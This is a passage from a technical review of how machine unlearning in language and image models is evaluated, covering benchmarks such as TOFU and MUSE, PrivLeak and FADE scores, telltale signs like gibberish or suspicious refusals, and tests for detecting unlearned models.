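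Yuan and colleagues consider this insufficient unlearning, but some of the 11 answers may be ordinary guesses. The unlearned model's answers had a ROUGE score of 0.42 against the correct ones, and a never-trained model's answers scored 0.41. Knowing how many of the 11 are leaks would require running the same program on the never-trained model's answers. Still, forget quality only measures the probabilities the model assigns to answers that GPT-4 wrote in advance, while users see the text the model generates.

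### MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, and far more of it than *TOFU*. Its News corpus consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, randomly divided into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a *holdout set* that none of the models train on. In its Books corpus, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan wiki about it, because a developer who removes the novels might still want the model to know what they are about.

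Like TOFU, MUSE produces the never-trained model by fine-tuning on the retain set alone. It starts from models chosen because they could not already have learned the material. For News it uses Llama-2-7B, which was released before the articles were published, and for Books it uses a model whose pretraining data did not contain the novels.

MUSE has six criteria. Three are for the people whose data the developer removes:

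- **Verbatim memorization.** The model gets the beginning of a passage from the forget set, and ROUGE measures how closely its continuation follows the real one.
- **Knowledge memorization.** The model answers questions about the forget set, and ROUGE compares its answers with the correct ones.
- **Privacy leakage.** A membership inference attack tries to detect that the forget set was in the training data.

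MUSE's other three criteria address the developer's concerns. They test whether the model can still answer questions about the retain set (its utility), whether unlearning still works with a larger forget set, and whether it still works after several removal requests in a row. In tests of gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, utility generally fell as the News forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. It also generally fell over four successive removal requests.

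### PrivLeak

The attack in MUSE, Min-K% Prob, uses only the tokens in a passage to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, because text from the training data usually contains few tokens with very low probabilities.

Lee and colleagues measure how well the attack works with a standard score called the AUC. In MUSE, this is the probability that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage from the holdout set. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. On the News corpus, the original model has an AUC of almost 0, because the forget set is much more familiar to it than the holdout set. The never-trained model has an AUC of 0.47.

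*PrivLeak* is the relative difference between the unlearned and the never-trained model:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{never-trained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{never-trained}}}.$$

An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.98 scores $(0.98 - 0.47)/0.47$, or about +108%. A large positive score means over-unlearning, and a large negative score means under-unlearning. The original model scores nearly −100%. Lee and colleagues accept anything between −5% and +5%.

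The never-trained model is useful here because forget-set and holdout passages may differ for reasons unrelated to training. If the forget set contained more unusual names, any model would assign its text lower probability, and the never-trained model's AUC would reflect this.

Over-unlearning can expose the forget set as badly as no unlearning at all. An attacker who knows that the model has an AUC of 0.98 can be right 98% of the time by picking the less familiar passage.

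### Results on the News corpus

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. Gradient ascent and NPO each appear in three versions: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's. The other two methods first train a copy of the original model further on the forget set. The task vector method subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. "Who's Harry Potter" keeps the original weights but lowers the probability of tokens that the further training made more likely.

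| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | PrivLeak (%) | Utility on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Never-trained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | +5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | +24.4 | 0 |
| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8 | 40.5 |
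| NPO, penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | +109.6 | 28.3 |

None of the methods comes close to the never-trained model in all four columns. Gradient ascent and NPO on their own score 0 for both kinds of memorization, while the never-trained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 because some wording and some answers are guessable. Both methods therefore overshoot the reference, and they reduce the model's utility to 0 after a single pass over the forget set.

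MUSE nevertheless counts these zeros as successes, because its memorization criterion only requires a score no higher than the never-trained model's. PrivLeak is the only criterion that penalizes a model for falling either above or below the never-trained reference.

Even PrivLeak can mislead when the model is broken. Gradient ascent has the best value in the table, +5.2%, just outside the accepted range. This is probably because the broken model assigns similarly low probabilities to forget-set and holdout passages, so the attack can barely distinguish them.

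"Who's Harry Potter" scores 19.7 on verbatim memorization, almost matching the never-trained model, but falls well below that model on knowledge. Lee and colleagues label its PrivLeak of +109.6% as under-unlearning, but by their rule a positive value means over-unlearning, so the label seems to be a mistake.

NPO with retain training shows why MUSE measures two kinds of memorization. The unlearned model can hardly continue any of the articles, but it answers questions about them much better than the never-trained model. A newspaper worried about copying might accept this, but a person mentioned in one of the articles probably would not.

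### Rare data

All of these scores are averages over the forget set, and Lee and colleagues say they did not study how unlearning affects under-represented groups. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested whether rare data are harder to remove. They define a minority as any part of the data that shares an uncommon value, whether or not that value is a demographic trait.

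One of their data sets consists of emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. The Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times, while 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, appears once. A randomly chosen forget set will therefore almost never include the rarest codes. Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of the same size:

1. randomly chosen emails;
2. the same emails with each area code changed to the rarest one;
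3. real emails with the rarest area codes.

The second set isolates the effect of rarity because the rest of each email is unchanged. The two sets also share a retain set, so one never-trained model can serve as the reference for both.

They measured PrivLeak with three membership inference attacks. In most cases, it was at least 20% larger for the rare data than for the random emails. With the small model GPT-2 and the same attack as in MUSE, gradient ascent left a PrivLeak of 15% for the random emails and 24% for the altered ones. (In this paper a positive value means under-unlearning, the reverse of MUSE.)

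The gap existed before any unlearning, at 30% for the random emails and 45% for the altered ones, so the main cause seems to be that models memorize unusual data more strongly. Some results with Llama-2-7B went the other way. Gradient ascent over-unlearned the random emails by 63% and the altered ones by only 46%. This may have the same cause, since the altered emails were more strongly memorized and there was more to remove.

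Wei and colleagues propose reporting the worst result of the three forget sets instead of the result for random data. This would matter to the woman in the Wikipedia article. She appears only once in the training data, so her case is probably more like the rare area code than the average case.

### Scores in 2026

Newer methods do much better on TOFU than the first four did. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested eleven methods on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged forget quality over five runs. Their own method, T3-Unlearning, came first on both forget sets they used. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, was the strongest competitor on the larger one.

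| Method | Forget quality, 5% forget set | Forget quality, 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.793 | 0.185 |
| SimNPO | 0.745 | 0.536 |
| T3-Unlearning | 0.914 | 0.671 |

T3-Unlearning doesn't change the original model's weights. Each time the model predicts a token, the method flattens the probabilities so that no token dominates. It then multiplies each probability by a classifier's estimate of how likely the token is to belong to retained text rather than the forget set. The classifier has 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

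The answers stay good, with an average ROUGE score of 0.90 outside the forget set, compared with 0.95 for the original model. But the flattening lowers the probability of the correct answers about the retained authors from 0.99 to 0.42. A never-trained model was trained on those answers as thoroughly as the original, so its probability should be near 0.99. Someone who tested the models on the retained authors could probably tell the unlearned model from a never-trained one immediately, but forget quality covers only the forget set. Anyone who obtained the weights could also recover the original model by leaving out the classifier.

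*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports forget quality and PrivLeak side by side on TOFU. Its method, ETW, is a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on the tokens where the model is most uncertain, which tend to carry the facts. WGA, an earlier method, concentrates on the tokens where the model is most confident. The results for the 10% forget set are as follows.

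| Model | Method | Forget quality | Passes at 0.05 | PrivLeak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | NPO | 0.09 | Yes | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | WGA | 0.005 | No | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ETW | 0.32 | Yes | −10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NPO | 0.08 | Yes | −35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | WGA | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | No | +19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ETW | 0.47 | Yes | −19 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | 0.47 | Yes | −15 |
| Llama-2-7B | WGA | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | No | +47 |
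| Llama-2-7B | ETW | 0.01 | No | +1 |

Forget quality and PrivLeak often give conflicting results. NPO passes on forget quality with all three models, but its PrivLeak is always outside the range that MUSE accepts. ETW on Llama-2-7B has an almost perfect PrivLeak but fails on forget quality. The results can conflict because forget quality depends on the probability the model assigns to right answers relative to wrong ones, while PrivLeak depends on the probability it assigns to the text itself, which may stay high even when right answers are no longer more probable than wrong ones.

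On the 1% forget set, forget quality hardly distinguishes the methods. The set has 40 questions, so the gap $D$ can only be a multiple of 1/40, and ties are common. Four methods applied to Llama 3.2 1B all have a forget quality of 0.92, but their PrivLeak values are −49%, +6%, +23% and +45%.

Both papers also used the never-trained model to choose each method's settings. Block and colleagues prioritized forget quality, and Koh and colleagues picked the best combination of forget quality and utility. A developer with a real removal request has no never-trained model to tune against, so they might well end up with worse settings.

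### Tests without a never-trained model

Both 2026 papers ran TOFU with OpenUnlearning, a shared code library, and kept the never-trained model as the reference. Such a model is easy to produce when the forget set comes from fine-tuning. It is much harder to produce when the original model learned the material during pretraining, and tests of that kind often omit it.

Koh and colleagues also used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but compared each unlearned model only with the original. ETW reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 53.0% to 36.5% and on a test of general knowledge from 45.0% to 35.2%. Without a never-trained model, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 36.5% comes from hazardous knowledge still in the model.

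Yuan and colleagues dropped the never-trained reference model when they tested unlearning on facts about 20 real people that Llama 3 could already recall. They argue that it is impractical to find and remove everything about a person from a huge pretraining corpus, and that nobody can predict how the resulting model would answer. Their replacement, a score called forget efficacy, rises as the model's answers have less in common with the correct ones. The method that produced garbled text in their TOFU experiment scored highest, at 0.93 out of 1. A never-trained model would lose points whenever a sensible guess came close to the correct answer.

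## What signs show that a model has been unlearned?

An unlearned model's own replies often give it away.

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked several versions of Llama 3.1 8B for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Hsiao is one of TOFU's invented authors, and her father is a civil engineer. A model never trained on the forgotten data can only guess. Its most likely answer is a professional videographer, followed by a respected dermatologist in Taipei and a massage therapist. Its ten most likely answers are all ordinary jobs, with a combined probability of about 72%.

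Cho and colleagues put the same question to five models that had unlearned the 10% forget set, each with a different method:

- **Gradient ascent** left a model that repeats the word "narratives". After gradient difference, the model repeats either "narratives" or "and".
- **Inverted hinge loss (IHL)** lowers the probability of the correct next token and raises that of the runner-up. This model repeats "the".
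- **NPO** left a model that writes unrelated text, such as remarks about what hairdressers do.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains a model to prefer one answer to another, in this case a refusal to the original answer. This model sometimes replies that its understanding doesn't cover the subject, and sometimes that the father is a civil engineer.

The DPO model still leaks the forgotten fact sometimes. Its other replies don't reveal the fact, but they look nothing like a never-trained model's guesses.

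The difference also appears in the probabilities that the models assign to answers. The next table reports these as negative log-likelihoods (NLL). An answer that the model is certain to give has an NLL of 0, and each increase of 2.3 means the answer is ten times less probable. Models A, B and C were never trained on the forgotten data and differ only in their random seed.

| Answer | A | B | C | DPO | NPO | IHL | Gradient ascent |
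|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 181.6 | 1,856 |
| Respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 208.7 | 2,112 |
| Accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 156.1 | 1,608 |

All the never-trained models give the dermatologist a high probability, but their probabilities for the videographer vary widely, with 30% in model A and 0.2% in model C. The videographer's probability is far lower in the unlearned models, at about 1 in 2 million in the DPO model and about 1 in 80 billion in the NPO model.

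In the reverse comparison, a never-trained model also gives most of the unlearned models' answers a much lower probability than the unlearned models do.

| Method | Sampled answer | NLL, unlearned model | NLL, never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Refusal | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| DPO | Civil engineer | 12.2 | 45.8 |
| IHL | "the", repeated | 20.4 | 89.0 |
| Gradient difference | "and", repeated | 93.5 | 89.0 |
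| Gradient ascent | "narratives", repeated | 100.5 | 152.0 |
| NPO | Remarks about hairdressers | 232.0 | 420.0 |

Every token adds to the NLL, so long answers have a high NLL under any model, and only numbers within the same row are comparable. The figures for the broken models are rough. The gradient ascent model repeatedly produced the same output in 100 trials, so that output's NLL under the model should be near 0, not 100.

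### FADE

Cho and colleagues turned this two-way comparison into a score called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). For a given question, let $p_n(x)$ be the probability that the never-trained model gives to an answer $x$, and $p_u(x)$ the probability that the unlearned model gives to it. Then

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_n}\left[\log\frac{p_n(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_n(x)}\right].$$

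The first term averages over answers sampled from the never-trained model, and the second over answers sampled from the unlearned model. In practice, each average uses 100 answers per question. FADE is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Never-trained model | Unlearned model that guesses | Unlearned model that refuses |
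|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Videographer | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| FADE | | 0.04 | 8.3 |

Both terms are necessary. If a model gives normal guesses half the time and gibberish the other half, every normal guess is half as probable as it should be, so the first term is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The second term is large because the never-trained model would almost never produce the gibberish.

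The FADE between two models never trained on the forgotten data isn't exactly 0, because their seeds differ. Cho and colleagues therefore trained three such models and used the FADE between them as a floor, the best score that an unlearning method could realistically reach. The floor was low and stable on TOFU, probably because a question about someone's profession allows little variety in the answers, even when the model has to guess.

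None of the five methods brought FADE close to its floor on any of TOFU's three forget sets. With DPO and NPO, FADE often levelled off far above the floor. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, it rose during unlearning, so these models moved further from the never-trained model than the original had been.

Cho and colleagues also use FADE to argue against forget quality, which they report as the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is a perfect match. On the 1% forget set, gradient ascent improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited forgotten answers word for word, including that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents are a florist and a game developer. The unlearned and never-trained models gave TOFU's paraphrased answers similar probabilities, but the unlearned model still gave the original wording a very high probability. When Cho and colleagues used the original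 wording instead of the paraphrase, the score dropped to −31.05.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score of −5.03 is still a clear fail, with a p-value of about 0.00001 against a threshold of 0.05. (The scores may really be natural logarithms, since two lists of 40 truth ratios can't produce a p-value as low as $10^{-31}$, but the model would still fail.) The example shows that forget quality can improve a lot while the model forgets nothing, but not that a model can pass while reciting the answers. IHL is a better example of a misleading score. On the 10% forget set, the model unlearned with IHL had nearly ideal forget quality and stayed useful elsewhere, even though it answered the question about Hsiao's father with a string of "the".

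FADE measures any difference between the unlearned and never-trained models, even one unrelated to the forgotten facts. The never-trained models tend to begin their answers with "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is". An unlearned model that made the same guesses but began with "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is" would score worse, even though it retained no more of the forgotten facts. A high FADE therefore shows that a model differs from never-trained models, but not that it has kept the data.

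### Van Gogh and the Streisand effect

The same problem arises with image generators. Cho and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on images in 50 artistic styles, then had it unlearn Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. Researchers usually test this kind of unlearning with a style classifier. They count it as successful if a request for Van Gogh produces images that the classifier doesn't label as Van Gogh.

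They also trained models that had never seen the three styles in this collection. When prompted for a Van Gogh, these models produced images in the wrong style, but the style was much the same for every seed, with a lot of blue and brown and wavy patterns in the background. Models unlearned with EDiff or ESD, two methods that did very well on the classifier test, produced images in no particular style.

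| Model asked for a Van Gogh | Images not recognized as Van Gogh | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Never-trained, different seed | 99% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

All four methods increased FADE, including for Monet and Picasso. These numbers aren't comparable with those for text, because calculating the likelihood of an image takes too much computing power and Cho and colleagues estimated it from how well each model removes noise. But the images show the difference between unlearned and never-trained models. EDiff and ESD in effect train the model to ignore the artist's name, whereas a never-trained model still responds to the name in its own way.

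Anyone who prompts this model with a few artists' names could notice that it produces a recognizable style for all of them except Van Gogh, and conclude that someone removed his. Cho and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. They take the term from Golatkar, Achille and Soatto's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2020).

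### Gibberish

Gibberish is the most obvious sign. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) defines it in the instructions for a language model that judges replies. Garbled characters, endless repetition, word salad and a confused mixture of languages all count, even if the reply contains the right answer. Clear but wrong answers and refusals don't count.

Automatic scores other than forget quality can also reward gibberish. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model unlearned with gradient ascent about the professions of an invented author's parents. It answered by repeating the word "always". The probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE score and an inverted version of the truth ratio were all 0, the best possible result on each.

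A model can do well against membership inference and still show signs of unlearning. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came second among 26 teams in an unlearning competition. The team merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. In its own tests, a membership inference attack on the merged model had an AUC of 0.501, almost exactly chance. But when the team asked for the email address of a person in the forget set, the model answered "6 6 6 6". The forget set was full of digits, and the team suspects that repeating a common one was an easy way for the model to reduce its training loss.

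The model gave the same answer when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. On 50 common-knowledge questions phrased like those in the forget set, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.35. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of damage to the way many unlearning methods penalize every token in the forgotten text, including common words that the model needs for everything else.

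How much an observer learns from gibberish depends on how many topics it affects. If a model answers "6 6 6" to everything, it is obviously broken, but nobody can tell which topic its developer wanted to remove. If it writes normally about everyone except the woman in the Wikipedia article, an observer can infer that the developer wanted to remove information about her.

*BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about the forgotten material, so the model sometimes answers with meaningless tokens. The paper argues that this can be better than a believable wrong answer because users can see that the model doesn't have the information, and adds that a developer could easily replace the gibberish with a standard "I don't know". Either reply would avoid misleading users, but it would also show an observer where to look for the forgotten material.

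### Wrong answers

Even the simplest unlearning methods don't always produce gibberish. *REDaCT* (2026) reports tests on TOFU with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. After gradient ascent and two of its variants, these models mostly invented details about TOFU's fictional authors. On the two larger forget sets, over 92% of the replies that didn't leak the original answer contained inventions. R²MU, by contrast, made the model's reasoning collapse in at least 95% of cases.

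Made-up answers are much harder to recognize as a sign of unlearning, because a never-trained model would make up answers too. Zhang, Qian and colleagues give an example from the BBC articles in MUSE. Before unlearning, a model correctly answered that nurses in Scotland had accepted a pay rise of 6.5%. Afterwards it answered 7%. No one could tell from this answer alone that the developer had changed the model.

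A method can also work on some models but leak the forgotten information on others. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that changes activations while the model is running. When asked about the florist and the game developer, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions gave answers clearly different from the original model's. The 8-billion-parameter version, with the same settings, gave both occupations.

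Li, Wang and colleagues found a less obvious leak after NPO. TOFU's answer to one question is that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. The unlearned model answered that she mainly writes in English. They explain that the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one sentence raises that of others, and much of the increase goes to rewordings of the same fact. This may well be what happened, but English is also an easy guess. If never-trained models usually say English too, the answer isn't evidence of a leak.

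### When is a refusal suspicious?

In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the never-trained model gave the refusal a negligible probability. But that model had just been fine-tuned on thousands of questions about authors, all of them paired with answers. An ordinary chatbot may refuse questions about people who weren't in its training data.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) traces such refusals to a signal inside the model that indicates whether a name is familiar. Strengthening the "unknown" signal in Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model, made it refuse almost every question. A chat model trained without the woman's article might refuse questions about her for the same reason.

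Models never trained on the forgotten data would differ in how often they refuse questions about it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma-4-12B refuses about 81% of the time when asked about real but unknown athletes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared many models and found that some often refuse to describe obscure people, while others always produce a confident biography.

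Refusing to answer a dangerous question, such as how a virus spreads, is no sign of unlearning, because many models refuse such questions as a result of their safety training. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that ordinary models refuse a substantial share of the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge when they have to answer in their own words. When the same questions are multiple-choice, the models almost never refuse, and they are about as accurate on the questions they would otherwise refuse as on the rest.

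Some unlearning methods train the model to refuse. Like TOFU, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses 100 differently worded refusals so that the model doesn't settle on a single phrase. That makes the wording a weaker sign of unlearning, but the model may still refuse questions about the forgotten authors much more often than questions about other authors. A model trained with *REDaCT*'s own method refuses every question in the forget set. In the same tests, a model trained with another method that also uses "I don't know" answers refused 74%, 13% and 42% of the questions in the three forget sets.

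A refusal is suspicious if the same model refuses less often, or more vaguely, when asked about comparable subjects. For example, if it readily guesses the birthplaces of little-known people from a country but responds that it has no information about one woman from there, this suggests that someone trained it to treat her differently.

### A matched-control test

An observer could check this without access to a never-trained model:

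1. Choose perhaps 50 other people who are about as obscure as the woman, with the same country, profession and amount of coverage online.
2. Ask the same 20 questions about everyone, several times each.
3. Sort the replies into correct answers, wrong guesses, refusals and gibberish without looking at the names.
4. Compare the woman's results with those of the other 50.

If the model doesn't treat her differently from the other 50 people, she is equally likely to have any rank among the 51, so the chance that she has the highest refusal rate is 1 in 51, or about 2%. With only ten people for comparison, it would be 1 in 11, which is too high to be strong evidence. Someone will always have the highest refusal rate, so an observer who tests many people to see who stands out needs a much stricter threshold.

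Finding good matches is the hardest part. Invented people are convenient because no model can have learned about them. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU's invented authors, and all ten models it tested scored 0% on questions about them. But a real person may appear in other documents that the developer kept, so a model never trained on the woman's article might still recognize her name. Using both real and invented people would be safer.

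Researchers have already built most of what such a test needs. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measures refusals with *UnknownBench*, which pairs answerable questions with ones that involve invented concepts or false premises. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) counts refusals with a program that searches for phrases such as "I don't know". The program catches about 91% of refusals and wrongly flags 2.3% of other replies. The paper also tests models with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure. This is useful because a system prompt can change the normal refusal rate.

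*Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) ran a simple version of the test on an image classifier that had unlearned randomly chosen photographs from CIFAR-10. The researchers compared the classifier's predictions on those photographs with its predictions on ones it had never seen. The patterns were similar, so they concluded that their method gave no extra hint about which photographs it had removed. The comparison was easy because photographs chosen at random are automatically comparable with the unseen ones, whereas there is no ready-made control group when a model unlearns a person or a topic.

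### Traces on unrelated questions

The signs so far all appear when someone asks about the forgotten subject. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) tried to recognize unlearned models from their answers to unrelated questions. They used RMU and NPO to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

They then trained classifiers to tell each unlearned model from its original. One classifier used the text of the replies, and another used the final-layer activations, which the model turns into probabilities for the next token. They trained both on replies to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The next table gives their accuracy on new MMLU questions, where random guessing would score 50%.

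| Model | RMU, text | RMU, activations | NPO, text | NPO, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The classifier hardly did better than chance on text from Zephyr-7B after RMU, but much better on text from Yi-34B. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Four models from different families are not much evidence for this, and unlearning was slightly harder to detect in Qwen than in the smaller Llama. On ordinary chat prompts, the accuracy for RMU was lower for every model, ranging from 50% to 87%.

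NPO is easy to detect because it did so much damage to the model. Yi-34B's score on MMLU fell from 72% to 42% after NPO, but only to 71% after RMU. In one example, Yi-34B answered an unrelated question about public health with a string of placeholder tokens that never appear in normal text, which a reader could notice without a classifier. We can therefore infer little from the NPO results about more careful methods that leave the rest of the model intact.

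A model unlearned with RMU still writes normally about other subjects, but Chen and colleagues found traces of the unlearning in its activations. The traces were clearest in the few middle layers that RMU edits. There, the unlearned and original models had visibly different values along the direction in which activations varied most from reply to reply, even on unrelated questions. In the final layer, the difference was no longer visible along any single direction, but a classifier that combined many directions could still detect it.

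A classifier trained on one model sometimes worked on another. The activation classifier trained on Zephyr-7B detected RMU in Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B with about 99% accuracy, and in Llama-3.1-8B with 75%. This suggests that RMU affects the activations of different models in similar ways. However, these tests included questions on the forgotten topics, where the signs of unlearning are much stronger. The classifier trained on Llama also reached no more than 58% accuracy on any other model.

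### The missing control

Chen and colleagues compare each unlearned model only with its original. A model never trained on the forgotten data would also differ from the original, because it comes from a different training run, and a classifier could probably learn to tell those two apart. The high accuracies therefore show that unlearning changed the models, as intended, but not that the unlearned models differ from models never trained on that data.

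It would also help to test the classifier on a model pretrained without the hazardous texts. If the classifier labelled that model "original", the trace would be specific to unlearning. If it labelled the model "unlearned", the supposed trace might only reflect the missing knowledge. Pretraining such a model would be expensive.

The second comparison takes much less compute. The researchers could fine-tune the original model for the same number of steps on something harmless, such as cooking recipes. Any fine-tuning changes the activations, and developers fine-tune models all the time. If the classifier also flagged the recipe model, it would be detecting fine-tuning in general. Chen and colleagues discuss several limitations of their study, such as the lack of larger and more specialized models, but they don't mention either control. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes one, checking on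 small image classifiers that its test doesn't flag a held-out retrained model.

The lack of a control matters in practice because Chen and colleagues worry about people searching public models for unlearned ones. Suppose 1% of those models have been unlearned, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both unlearned models and others. Among 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 unlearned ones but also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one in six flagged models would be unlearned. If the detector also reacted to ordinary fine-tuning, the share would be far lower.

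### What an observer could learn about the forgotten topic

Chen and colleagues tested whether someone who already knows that a model has been unlearned can tell if a single prompt belongs to the forgotten topics. They used four measures of the model's next-token probabilities, including how evenly the probabilities are spread and how far they have moved from the original model's. Measuring that change requires a copy of the original model.

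On hazardous questions, RMU and NPO changed the spread of Zephyr-7B's next-token probabilities in opposite directions. Entropy, a standard measure of this spread, is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probabilities become more even. It rose from 2.0 to 3.9 after RMU and fell to almost 0 after NPO. On unrelated questions, RMU hardly changed entropy, while NPO reduced it from 3.4 to 0.5.

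Chen and colleagues used these measures to classify more than 70% of prompts correctly in a test where half were on the forgotten topics. That accuracy is too low to rely on a single prompt, but an observer could use many. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 20 prompts on the same subject would be correct about 95% of the time. The errors are probably related, though, because a model may respond oddly to a whole subject for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

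*Watch the Weights* (2025) gets similar information from the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. Its method flagged 36% to 95% of uses that involved unlearned content, depending on the model, and less than 2% of the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses such traces to prove who owns a model. A developer makes the model forget a few chosen pairs of prompts and answers, and can later show that it gives those answers unusually low probabilities.

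Finding out what a model forgot may do little harm when it is a broad topic such as virology, which a developer might announce anyway, but it can be a serious problem for a private person. Someone who notices that a chatbot treats a particular woman differently from similar people may conclude that she asked to be removed, and start to wonder why. The questions that trigger the strange behaviour can reveal more. If a medical chatbot refuses to answer only when someone asks about a certain patient and HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the connection, as Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*.

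## Do the two models still match inside and after further training?

Even if an unlearned model gives the same answers as a never-trained one, its middle layers may still compute facts from the woman's Wikipedia article. Anyone who trained the model further might get it to state those facts again, which would matter to her if the developer published the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.

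### How equal outputs can hide different activations

A network's last layer, often called the head, turns the previous layer's activations into a prediction, but it doesn't have to use all of them. Suppose there are two activations and the head ignores the second. If the never-trained model computes (1, 0) for a sentence from the article and the unlearned model computes (1, 3), their outputs are identical, but anyone who can look at the activations can see the difference.

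*Erased, but Not Gone* includes a short proof of the general case. Let $h$ be the activations and $W$ the weights of the head, so that the output is $Wh$. If the activations have more dimensions than the output, some nonzero vector $z$ satisfies $Wz = 0$. An unlearned model can then compute $h + z$ on the forget set and $h$ everywhere else. It gives the same outputs as a retrained model because $W(h + z) = Wh$.

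Image classifiers usually meet this condition, since they have hundreds of activations in their last layer and perhaps ten classes. Language models usually don't, because their vocabulary has more tokens than their last layer has activations. Any leftover information in a language model would more likely be in an earlier layer, since later layers can discard it. The proof shows only that hidden differences are possible, so we need experiments to find out whether real methods leave them.

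### Comparing activations with ten retrained models

*Erased, but Not Gone* used seven published methods to make ResNet-18 classifiers forget the airplane class of CIFAR-10. It also retrained ten models without airplanes, each with a different random seed, and measured how much they differed from one another. An unlearned model outside that range differs from the retrained models by more than training randomness would explain.

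Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is based on how similar the activations for each pair of images are within each model. The score is higher when the pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and reordering the neurons doesn't change the score.

They also tried a linear probe. They froze each network, replaced its head, and trained the new head on all ten classes, including airplanes. If the new head recognizes airplanes easily, the activations still separate them from everything else.

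| Model | Airplanes recognized by its own head | CKA with retrained models, airplanes | Airplanes recognized by a new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | 98.2% |
| Retrained, not among the ten | 0% | 0.80 | 45.1% |
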